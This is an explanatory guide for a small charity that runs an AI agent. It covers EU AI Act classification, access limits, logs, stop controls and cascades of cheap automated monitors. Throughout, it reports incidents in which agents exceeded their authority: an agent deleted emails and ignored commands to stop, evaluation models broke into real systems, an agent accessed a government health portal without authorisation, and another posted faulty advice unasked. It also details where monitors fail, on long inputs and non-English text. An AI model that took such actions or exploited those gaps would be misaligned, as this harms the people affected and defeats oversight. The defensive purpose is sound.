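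Leaving the final decision to a caseworker would not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. In the Commission's draft examples, a system that recommends whether to grant a benefit is high-risk even though a caseworker receives the recommendation. So is a chatbot that gives caseworkers legal answers tailored to an applicant's eligibility. A tool that only translates applications or summarises reports is exempt, but if it summarises, the caseworker must review the relevant information before deciding. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* notes that the draft also covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting an eligibility decision into several harmless-looking steps may not avoid the classification.

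These readings could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that authorities will still use the guidelines as a benchmark.

| What the agent does | Likely status | What follows |
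|---|---|---|
| Decides on payments from the charity's own donations | Not high-risk | The charity supports its staff's understanding of AI. The provider must design the agent so that tenants know they are dealing with AI. |
| Decides or recommends payments from a council fund, using a product sold for that purpose | High-risk, with the charity as deployer | Article 26 applies from 2 December 2027, unless the exemption for older systems delays it |
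| Does the same with a general-purpose agent that the charity has adapted | High-risk, and the charity may be the provider | The charity may have the provider's duties as well, including Articles 12, 14, 72 and 73 |
| Summarises applications to a council fund, which a caseworker then reads and decides | Exempt if the role stays this narrow | The provider documents why the system is exempt and registers it |

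If the charity took on the council's fund, it would do best to keep the agent in the exempt role, but this would take staff time. After checking the eviction emails, caseworkers could decide at most 40 payments a week at four minutes each, and that would leave no time to review case records.

If the agent decided on the payments itself, the charity would have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months instead of 90 days. Moira Bell and the other owners might need training, and the charity would have to tell every applicant that the system was involved. As a private body providing a public service, it would probably also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

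None of the uses in point 5 covers advice on contesting an eviction, so an agent that only gave such advice would probably not be high-risk under the Act. But the charity rated a wrong eviction date as a high-stakes harm, and it would have to keep reviewing those emails to meet its own guarantee.

Data protection law applies to the charity whether or not the AI Act does. In both the UK and the EU, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The charity's fourth guarantee allows two working days to list what the agent did. If staff discovered a breach at 5 p.m. on a Friday, they would have to report it by 5 p.m. on Monday, but the list might not be ready until Tuesday. The law allows them to send an initial report and add details later, so the charity can keep its two-day limit as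 long as someone is responsible for sending the first report on time.

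## How to set access limits, keep logs and make the system stoppable

Access limits, logs and a stop control need very little computing power. They mainly require staff time for setup and testing. Two of the charity's four guarantees depend on them. The charity meets the first guarantee by limiting the agent's payments. To meet the fourth, that staff can halt the agent and list what it did, the charity needs a working stop control and complete logs.

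### Choosing the limits

These are the charity's settings, all invented.

| Limit | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | The agent has its own account in every system and never uses a caseworker's login | User settings in each system |
| Least privilege | It can read and edit open housing cases, but can't delete records, open staff files or change its own permissions | Case system |
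| Spending cap | £150 per tenant and £2,000 in total in any seven days | Payment system |
| Sending cap | 5 emails a day to any one address and 250 a day in total | Email system |
| Permitted recipients | It pays only accounts that a caseworker has confirmed, and emails only people who have written in or whose address is on the case file | Payment and email systems |
| Network restriction | It can connect only to the charity's case, email and payment systems | Provider's settings |
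| Staged actions | Payments wait one hour before release, and the case system saves the old version of any record the agent edits | Payment and case systems |

Several of these limits depend on the agent having its own credentials. If it logged in as Ruth Pryce, it would have all her permissions, and staff could not lock it out without locking her out too. The log would also attribute the agent's overnight edits to her. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that actions taken under a trusted identity look legitimate in audit logs, which delays detection. It recommends credentials that expire when a job is finished, though a charity with no engineer may have to accept whatever expiry its software offers.

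The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The charity's agent moves money and reads tenants' files, so it goes beyond that advice. The trustees should therefore ask whether the agent needs each permission. Removing its ability to delete records, for example, would hardly affect the service.

The sending cap limits the out-of-office loop, which none of the first three guarantees covered. The tenant would now get 5 emails overnight instead of 300. The agent handles about 140 tasks on an average working day, so the overall cap of 250 leaves room for a busy one.

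How well a list of permitted recipients limits the agent depends on the procedure for adding to it. If the agent could mark a bank account as confirmed, the list wouldn't restrict it at all. The email rule is weaker, because the charity can't list every tenant in advance. It stops the agent from sending a case file to a stranger, but not from sending it to a different tenant who has also written in.

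Staging gives staff time to undo an action that would otherwise be final. For example, they can easily cancel a payment while it waits in a queue. The one-hour hold raises the time to harm for a wrong payment from 10 seconds to just over an hour. The after-the-fact monitor, which took about 11 minutes from detection to correction, would then be fast enough to serve as a second safeguard after the caps. However, the hold makes a tenant with no heating wait an extra hour, and it helps only when someone is at work to respond.

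Whether an action can be undone depends on the system that the agent changes as well as on the agent. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that, without its user's approval, booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not reverse the removal. A saved copy of the waiting list would have let the gym's staff restore the customer's place.

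Some products won't have all these settings. If the email system can't cap messages per address, the charity should record the gap and decide whether to accept it, instead of writing the limit into the agent's instructions and treating the problem as solved.

### Why the limits have to be outside the model

A language model may misread an instruction, lose track of it during a long task or follow a conflicting one hidden in an email. A payment system with a £150 limit will still refuse a £151 payment, regardless of the model's output.

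The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to check with her before acting. By her account, it began deleting emails in bulk and continued despite her commands to stop, until she ended its processes on her device. Both the confirmation rule and the stop commands were messages to the model, and both failed. Denying the agent permission to delete emails would have prevented the loss.

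An instruction can also describe a limit that does not exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on tests in which the company's models had to break into simulated computer networks. According to the prompt, the test environment had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the environment. Neither company knew. In six test runs, models reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations.

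Meta disclosed a similar case in August. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) attributes the model's internet access to an error by Meta's evaluation partner. In OpenAI's July incident, by contrast, the test environment was isolated, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw.

At Anthropic, the network restriction was misconfigured. The company says it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests began and by monitoring the logs as the tests ran. The charity can do a small version of the first check by having Moira Bell log in as the agent and try to pay an unconfirmed account, open a staff file and delete a record. The provider would have to show that the agent can't reach other websites.

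We can't tell from these incidents how often a small deployer's agent would exceed its limits. The laboratories had asked their models to attack computer systems, which an agent that answers housing enquiries isn't asked to do, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it applies to its public models. The misunderstanding is more relevant, because any charity that buys a hosted agent relies on another company to set some of the agent's limits, and each may assume that the other has set them.

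### What each log entry should contain

To keep its fourth guarantee, the charity needs to know what the agent received, did and changed. One log entry per action is enough if it contains the seven fields below. The example entry records an invented payment.

| Field | Example | What it helps staff find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 | The order of events, and who else was affected in the same period |
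| Model version | The provider's version number | Whether a fault began with an update |
| Input reference | Email 58213 | What the agent was responding to |
| Tool called | Create payment | What it tried to do |
| Data touched | Case 4471, tenant's confirmed bank account | Whose information or money was involved |
| Result | £60 accepted, held until 11:42 | Whether the action took effect |
| Approver | None for the payment; S. Khan confirmed the account on 2 October | Which person, if any, checked it |

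A task number on every log entry lets staff group the steps of each task. Srikumar and Nguyen propose that the industry agree on a shared log format covering the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) guidance also mentions logging outcomes, which matters because the same request may lead to a refused payment or a completed one.

Sources disagree about whether to log the agent's reasoning, the text that many models write as they work through a task. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends monitoring internal reasoning as well as inputs and outputs. Srikumar and Nguyen advise against recording every reasoning step because of the cost. The charity can list the agent's actions without this text, but it may help explain them. Anthropic's investigators used it to establish that one model had recognised that its target was a real system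 and continued the attack, while another had stopped. If the provider makes the reasoning available, the charity could keep it for 14 days, long enough to use it in the weekly review of case records.

Log entries should come from the systems that carry out the actions. The payment system records whether £60 left the account, whereas the agent may only report that it did. The agent should not be able to alter the log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a hypothetical example of an agent that has wide permissions so that it can install security updates. When someone also asks it to tidy up the firewall logs, it deletes them.

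### Storage, retention and privacy

Storage costs the charity almost nothing. Suppose each task involves 12 actions and each entry takes up one kilobyte:

*700 tasks × 12 entries × 1 KB = 8.4 MB a week*

Ninety days of entries come to about 108 MB. If the charity also kept the full text of everything the agent read and wrote, at an assumed 200 KB per task, it would need 140 MB a week, or 1.8 GB for 90 days. Storing that would cost less than 4p a month, at an assumed price of 2p per gigabyte per month. Storage becomes a problem at a larger scale, as at the bank in Srikumar and Nguyen's example, which processes thousands of clients each day.

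Privacy is a better reason for the charity to keep less. A full-text log would put details of tenants' debts, illnesses and family disputes in a second place where somebody could steal or misuse them. An input reference avoids this by pointing to the original email, such as email 58213, without copying it. The reference is useless once someone deletes the email, so the charity has to keep both for the same period. The log should never contain passwords. Only the four guarantee owners and their deputies need to read it.

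The Digital Transformation Agency warns that agents may retain excessive data and calls for clear rules on retention and deletion. The charity chose its 90-day retention period, and a legal duty may require a longer one. An incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, suggests that 90 days can be barely long enough. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

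| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
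| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

Detection and reporting were both slow. OpenAI found the access through a retrospective review and then took about another month to report it. The agency had not noticed the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

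If somebody told the charity about a fault after 83 days, it would have a week left before it deleted the relevant log entries. If it waited for staff to confirm the report, as the agency did, it would have two days. The charity should therefore suspend deletion as soon as it receives any report of a fault, before checking whether the report is right. It should also publish a contact address for these reports and have someone check it every working morning.

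The case is a poor guide to how long a small deployer would take to find a problem in its own logs, because OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, while 90 days of the charity's work comes to about 9,000 tasks. If the charity found a problem late, the more likely reason would be that nobody had looked. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, so the case also doesn't show that late discovery always does great harm.

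### When a sample of the logs is enough

Srikumar and Nguyen cite network-traffic sampling as a precedent. A monitoring protocol such as NetFlow may log only one in every 1,000 packets, the small units in which networks send data.

Random sampling works for detecting large patterns. If an intruder copies a database in 10,000 packets, a random sample of one in 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is roughly 1 in 22,000. But if the harm takes a single packet, the sample will miss it 999 times out of 1,000.

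Sampling can miss a wrong payment, just as it can miss the single packet. If the charity kept the logs of only one task in ten, it could still estimate how often the agent made mistakes, or notice that the average task had doubled in length. But if a tenant asked why her payment went to the wrong account, there would be a 90% chance that the charity had no record of the task. It also could not list every affected task, so it would break its fourth guarantee.

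Anthropic's review shows what a laboratory could lose in the same way. The company checked 141,006 runs and found the six that mattered, four of which affected one organisation and two of which affected one other organisation each. If it had kept a random tenth of its logs, it would have had a 47% chance of holding at least one of the six runs, and only about a 1 in 300 chance of finding out about all three organisations.

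The charity should therefore log every action that changes something or discloses information. It can log just a sample of the material it would use only to study trends, such as response times or the agent's discarded drafts. Staff can review a sample of the action logs, but keeping the full set lets them go back to a task that seemed unimportant at the time.

### Who can stop the agent, and what happens to its work

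Anyone on the charity's staff can halt the agent. A needless halt delays some replies by a few hours, but if a volunteer who spots a fault has to find a manager first, the search could use up the fifteen minutes in which the charity has promised to act. Only Alan Marsh or his deputy can restart the agent, after the owner of the affected guarantee agrees.

The stop control must not depend on the agent's cooperation, as Summer Yue discovered. To stop the agent, the charity's staff suspend its accounts, starting with the payment system, and then pause it through the provider's control panel. Separate accounts also let staff stop only some of the agent's work. If a fault affects only payments, they can suspend that account and leave the agent to answer general enquiries, an example of what the Australian Cyber Security Centre calls graceful degradation.

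A halt can itself cause harm if nobody deals with unfinished work. Suppose the agent has told a tenant that £60 is on its way, and staff halt it while the payment is still in the one-hour queue. If the halt freezes the queue and nobody looks at it, the tenant waits for money that never arrives. If staff later restart the agent and it begins the task again, it may create a second payment. The charity needs three rules:

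- A halt freezes all queued payments and emails, and a caseworker releases or cancels each one.
- Staff use the log to find every task that had started but not finished, and either complete it by hand or undo it.
- Each payment request has a unique reference, so that the payment system refuses a duplicate after a restart.

The charity also needs a fallback service, or staff will hesitate to use the stop control. It can send tenants an automatic reply saying that answers will take longer and giving a phone number for urgent problems. Suppose that four of the 140 tasks on an average day concern eviction dates and five are requests for emergency payments. Caseworkers could handle those nine by hand in two and a quarter hours, at 15 minutes each, though they would have to postpone other appointments. The remaining 131 can wait a day or two.

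Outside office hours, there may be nobody available to stop the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The charity could suspend the agent's email account after ten refused messages in an hour, which would stop the midnight loop without waking anyone. This rule will also stop the agent on some nights when nothing serious is wrong, and tenants will then have to wait until morning for replies.

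### A timed drill

A drill tests whether the charity can halt the agent within its 15-minute limit. Alan Marsh picks a quiet hour and, without warning the other staff, gives a volunteer a report of an invented fault. He starts timing when the volunteer receives it. The times below are invented.

| Step | First drill | Second drill |
|---|---|---|
| The report reaches someone who knows how to halt the agent | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
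| That person finds the instructions and logs in | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| They suspend the payment account | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| They suspend the email and case accounts and pause the agent | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| They confirm that the agent's accounts no longer work | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 18 minutes | 10 minutes |

The charity exceeds the time limit in its first drill by three minutes and spends most of the drill looking for the right person and the instructions. Before the second drill, it shows everyone how to halt the agent and pins a one-page guide beside each desk. Neither change requires any spending on software.

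After suspending the agent's account, the person running the drill should attempt a £1 payment from the agent's existing session and check that it fails. Some systems check an account's permissions at login and rely on the result for hours, so an account that looks suspended may still be able to act.

After the halt, staff should clear the queue, run the fallback service for an hour and restart the agent. Marsh should also pick a task from two months ago and ask for a full account of it within two working days. The charity could repeat the drill twice a year, and again whenever the provider changes the product significantly or a guarantee owner leaves.

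### Whether limits make monitoring unnecessary

Some people argue that a deployer should put its effort into limits and skip monitoring, because nobody needs to watch an agent that can't do anything seriously harmful. A limit based on an exact rule blocks an action before it causes harm and works equally well at any hour, and staff don't have to measure how often it catches failures. Monitors miss some failures, raise false alarms and take staff away from other work.

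Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits cover only foreseen failures, though the spending cap is a partial exception. A stronger reply is that the agent can cause harm while doing what it is supposed to do. The charity's agent answers questions about evictions, and limiting its accounts or recipients won't stop it from giving a tenant the wrong date.

An AI agent's answer also led to a two-hour data exposure at Meta in March 2026. An engineer had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used the agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without the colleague's permission. Its advice was wrong, and when an employee followed it, engineers without authorisation gained access to large amounts of company and user data. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, said that the agent had only answered a question and that other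 checks by the engineer would have prevented the incident. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos of the safety company RAIDS AI points out that the agent didn't need privileged access to cause the exposure because a person trusted it.

Meta seems to have lacked two basic components, a step that held the agent's reply until a person approved it and a safeguard that stopped one employee from opening up the data by mistake. Correction was also slow, as restoring the proper access took two hours. Tighter limits on what the agent could read would have made no difference. The public accounts don't include how Meta noticed the problem, so it is unclear whether a monitor would have caught it sooner. They also don't show how much damage the same mistake would do at a small organisation, where one employee may have far less data to expose, but a caseworker could easily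 follow bad advice from the charity's agent.

Limits can also fail without anyone realising. Anthropic had foreseen that its models might reach the internet but believed that they couldn't. Three months after the earliest incidents, it found from its logs that they had. The case supports both limits and logs, because the log review uncovered the break-ins, but a working network restriction would have prevented them.

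It therefore makes most sense to rely on limits when an agent does a narrow job through systems that enforce exact rules. Partnership on AI recommends layering controls before, during and across an agent's steps because no single control catches every failure. A charity with four hours a week can't maintain many layers, but it can add them where the limits are weakest. Moira Bell can rely on the caps for most payment problems, but Tom Adeyemi still has to read the eviction emails.

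## How to choose automated monitors on a small computing and latency budget

After reading the eviction emails, the charity's staff have time to review only about 40 of the other 680 tasks each week. An automated monitor can check all 680 for a few euros.

### Four types of monitor

A fixed rule matches text or numbers exactly. It might hold any email that contains the word "eviction" and a date, or flag any task that took more than 50 steps.

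A guard model is a separate, usually small, language model trained on labelled examples to classify inputs, outputs or actions as acceptable or not.

A large-model judge is a general-purpose language model that takes written instructions and the material to check, and returns a verdict. Staff can change what it checks for by rewriting the instructions.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model has already computed while processing each token (a word or part of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total passes a threshold.

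| Monitor | Cost per check | Rough delay | Access needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Almost nothing | Milliseconds | The text or proposed action | Knowledge of the work, and of the software's settings |
| Guard model | Low | From under a second to a few seconds | The text or proposed action | Choosing a threshold, and running the model if nobody hosts it |
| Activation probe | Almost nothing | Almost none | The model's internal states | Machine-learning engineering |
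| Large-model judge | Highest | Several seconds | The text or proposed action, and the facts to check it against | Writing clear instructions and testing the verdicts |

Probes take little compute because they reuse activations the monitored model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

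Probes need far less computation than language models, but they are less accurate than the best ones. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with guard models and judges of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The monitors had to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Across six test sets, the probes did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

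Such a monitor would help the charity find the tasks in which a mistake would matter, but not the mistakes themselves. It could also give wrong ratings because of the charity's vocabulary. The charity's agent handles emergency payments every day, and one probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes because of the word "emergency".

Probes may also be better at recognising a subject than at checking a claim. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built very small probes that each combined about four features of the model's internal states with simple logic, such as "this or that, but not the other". On 13 tasks that depended on what a text contained, such as detecting spam, these probes beat a much larger one by an average of 2.6 percentage points. On 11 tasks that depended on how statements related to each other, such as whether one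 followed from another, they trailed it by 5.6 points. Such a probe might identify emails about evictions quite well but fail to detect that the date in one contradicts the landlord's notice.

*GateWatch* reports that a model kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput with a thousand of these probes running together on one graphics processor. In a separate test with live requests, the 99th-percentile delay per generation step rose by 5.5%. However, many of the thousand probes were synthetic, and the accuracy figures come from fixed test sets. Spanioli and David have not yet tried their probes on a working agent.

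### What users of a hosted model can run

A hosted service returns text but keeps the model's internal states on the provider's servers, so the charity can't run a probe on its agent, however large its budget. To use one, it would need an engineer and would have to switch to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, and run it on its own or rented hardware. Collecting examples would be easier, since McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled cases from the setting where a probe will be used can improve it significantly.

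Some providers run probes themselves. Anthropic uses them to detect requests for help with weapons, and Google uses them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, states that the company monitors all of the model's tool use for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost". Customers benefit from this monitoring without setting it up. But these systems are designed to detect dangers that concern the provider, and none of them would detect that a tenant has received the wrong date.

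For its own failures, the charity has four options:

- fixed rules in its email, case and payment software
- a moderation service, which detects content such as threats or talk of self-harm
- a guard model, either hosted by a company or installed on an office computer
- a large-model judge, through an ordinary paid account.

A moderation service could alert staff to a tenant in danger, but it can't assess housing advice. A judge model can, but it needs the landlord's notice and the charity's guidance on deadlines to check whether a date in the agent's email is right. With the email alone, it can only assess whether the date looks plausible. Sending those documents to a second company brings data protection duties, so the charity might prefer a judge from the provider that already hosts its agent. The drawback is that two models from the same provider may miss the same errors.

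A more expensive judge isn't always better. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave several Google models the same instructions for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the short attack requests, while the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16%. Pro wrongly flagged fewer legitimate security questions, 6.7% against Flash's 14.1%. Google has since released newer models, but a deployer can still save money by testing the cheaper model first.

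### Blocking, streaming and after-the-fact checks

The same monitor can run at different moments, and the choice affects delay more than the type of monitor does.

A blocking monitor delays an output or action for as long as the check takes. Suppose the charity's judge takes six seconds per check (an invented figure). Nobody waiting for an email will notice that delay, but the agent takes about 12 actions per task, so checking each one would add 72 seconds to every task. At €0.05 a check, it would also cost €420 a week. The charity should hold only the actions it can't easily undo, such as sending an email, until they have been checked, and check the rest afterwards.

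It also has to decide what happens when a blocking monitor is out of service. Emails that contain advice should wait for a person, because otherwise a fault in the monitor would remove the protection without anyone noticing. An automatic acknowledgement can go out unchecked.

A streaming check examines a response while the model is still generating it. Cunningham and colleagues describe classifiers that evaluate tokens in small batches, where one flag stops the rest of the response. The reader sees the opening almost at once, but may read something harmful before the check stops it. Unfinished text is also harder to assess. If two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, a badly trained monitor may flag the paragraph in both. Cunningham and colleagues designed their training method to avoid this. Streaming suits a chat window, but it wouldn't help the charity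 with emails, because a tenant receives the whole message at once.

An after-the-fact monitor adds no delay to the service, but its running time counts towards the time to detect. If the charity runs a judge over the day's records every night, a wrong case entry waits up to 24 hours to be checked, and over a weekend it takes longer for someone to read the flag. A nightly run is soon enough for case records, which the charity has 14 days to correct, but would be too late for a payment.

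### The cost of a cascade

A deployer can have most of an expensive monitor's accuracy for much less money by arranging two monitors in a cascade. A cheap check examines everything and passes only some cases to a costlier one. The average cost per case is

*C = c₁ + r × c₂*

where *c₁* is the cost of the first stage, *c₂* is the cost of the second, and *r* is the share of cases passed on. The cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on everything as long as *c₁* is less than (1 − *r*) × *c₂*.

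The same formula gives the average delay. If the first stage takes half a second, the second takes six seconds, and 10% of cases go on to the second stage, the average delay is 1.1 seconds. But those 10% take 6.5 seconds each, and a deployer that promises a maximum response time has to plan for them.

Anthropic's monitoring system provides a check on the cost formula. The company built it to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, then

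*C = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433*

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77%, the share the paper reports. Although it is cheaper per use than the second stage, it makes up most of the spending because it runs on everything, so it is the better place to look for savings. Doubling the cost of the second stage would raise the total by only 23%.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with a probe that used almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. By the formula, this reduces compute from 0.433 to 0.055, in line with the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

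| Version of the system | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks on inputs and outputs | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe as its first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

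Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, reports that the final system's overhead would be about 1% of the cost of running the model if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The company's first published classifiers added 23.7%. The two-stage version cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier before it, but a factor of three came from a more efficient second-stage model rather than the cascade design.

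The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic in which a system's verdicts normally have no effect. Anthropic tested robustness by red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew harmful detail on more than five of the eight test questions, but no universal jailbreak, which would have worked on all eight.

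The savings are better established than the improvement in robustness. If the final system had been just as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the main testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

A small deployer can use the cost formula but shouldn't copy the thresholds. Requests for help with weapons are extremely rare, so Anthropic can tune its system to flag one exchange in 2,000. About 1.4% of the charity's tasks go wrong. If its monitor also flagged only one task in 2,000, it could catch at most 3.5% of the failures.

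### A cascade for the charity

Suppose a judge costs the charity €0.05 per task and a small hosted guard model costs €0.002. The guard model passes 10% of tasks on to the judge. These prices and all the catch rates below are invented.

*Judge on every task: 700 × €0.05 = €35 a week*

*Cascade: 700 × (€0.002 + 0.1 × €0.05) = €4.90 a week*

The cascade saves about €30 a week but catches fewer failures. If the guard model passes on 90% of the failures, and the judge catches 85% of those it receives, the pair catches

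*0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, or about 77%*

The judge alone would have caught 85%. With 10 failures a week, the cascade would miss about 44 more a year than the judge alone and save the charity about €1,565, or roughly €35 for each extra failure missed. That saving is worthwhile if the failures are clumsy replies, but not if they are wrong eviction dates. The charity could therefore send every email about an eviction straight to the judge and use the cascade for everything else.

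The multiplication assumes that the judge does as well on the cases it receives as on failures in general. The pair could catch almost 85% of failures if the two monitors tend to miss the same ones, but would catch 75% if they miss entirely different ones. The charity can find the actual rate only by testing the two together.

A cascade also reduces false alarms, since both stages have to flag a task before staff see it. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable tasks it receives, running it on every task would give staff about 43 flags a week, compared with about 11 from the cascade.

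### Using two thresholds

In the charity's cascade, the judge reviews only the tasks that the guard model flags, and it can clear them. The cascade therefore misses a failure if either model clears it, and the judge can wrongly clear even a failure that the guard model flagged with near certainty.

A cascade with two thresholds avoids some of these losses. The system clears tasks with low scores, immediately flags those with high scores, and sends only those in between to the judge. The table groups tasks from a hypothetical week by the guard model's score.

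| Guard model's score | Failures | Acceptable tasks | Filter | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 3 | Judge decides | Flag |
| Middle | 5 | 58 | Judge decides | Judge decides |
| Low | 1 | 629 | Clear | Clear |

The filter sends nine failures to the judge, which catches 85% of them, or 7.65 on average. With two thresholds, the system catches four failures outright and the judge catches 85% of the other five, for a total of 8.25. That is about 83% of all failures, close to the 85% the judge would catch alone. The bill falls slightly, to €4.55, because the judge handles 63 tasks instead of 70. But staff have to review three acceptable tasks that the judge might have cleared. If the high-scoring group contained 30 acceptable tasks, the charity would need to raise the upper threshold.

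Kramár and colleagues used this design at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe decided the clear-cut cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the rest. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Its measured error was slightly lower, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so it may not be more accurate than Flash alone. The result does suggest that running Flash on the clear-cut cases would have improved accuracy little, if at all. The error score reflects Google's priorities, because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A charity that worried more about missed failures would choose different thresholds.

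McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases with probe scores nearest the middle of the range to a language model, then averaged its score with the probe's. One guard model with 8 billion parameters did as well checking 40% of cases this way as it did checking all of them alone. Even guard models weaker than the probe improved the result, apparently because they made different mistakes. Combining a probe with the best judge came close to the judge's performance alone with much less computing, but did not exceed it.

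The same principle can work inside a single probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that starts with the simple weighted sum and stops there if the answer is clear. Otherwise it adds terms that capture how pairs and larger groups of activations occur together. On average, this took only slightly more computation than the simple sum and performed about as well as calculating every term.

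The charity can build a two-threshold cascade without a probe, using either a guard model that returns a score or a few fixed rules. One rule could clear any acknowledgement that exactly matches an approved template. Another could flag any email that gives a phone number missing from the charity's list of advice lines. Everything else would go to the judge. That might be far more than 10% of tasks, so the charity should count how many cases the rules leave for the judge in a week before estimating the cost.

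### Long documents

Monitors that work on short messages can fail on long ones. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 13.7% of attack requests in short inputs and 99.1% in long ones. The long inputs contained hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly computer code. The probe averaged its scores over the whole input, so the few tokens in the request hardly changed the average.

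Probes that scored each input by its most suspicious short stretch did much better. The one Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3% of attacks in long inputs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. But a related design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, because a long text almost always contains a token that looks suspicious on its own.

Cheap language models can have the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller version of Flash, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, while Flash missed 6% of the long ones. The charity's case files are much shorter than these long inputs, but some run to hundreds of pages, so it should include its longest files when it tests a monitor. It can also avoid much of the problem by giving the judge only the agent's email, the tenant's message and the landlord's notice.

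### Languages other than English

Language models learn from far more English than Somali or Tigrinya, and developers often test monitors mainly in English. A monitor's published catch rate may therefore not hold for a tenant who writes in another language.

An overall catch rate can hide differences between languages. Suppose that 70 of the charity's 700 weekly tasks are in languages other than English, and that a guard model catches 80% of failures in English but only 40% in other languages. Its overall catch rate would be 76%, but it would catch failures half as often for the tenants least able to spot a mistake in an English-language legal document. McKenzie and colleagues included a multilingual test set among their six test sets, but an average across all six cannot show how well a monitor handles any one language.

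A weak first stage does particular harm in a cascade, because the judge never sees the failures that it clears. The charity could skip the guard model for tasks in other languages and send them straight to the judge:

*630 × €0.007 + 70 × €0.05 = €7.91 a week*

This costs about €3 more than the ordinary cascade. Large models usually handle more languages than small ones, but the charity would still need to test the judge. It could ask bilingual caseworkers to write ten wrong answers in each of the most common languages.

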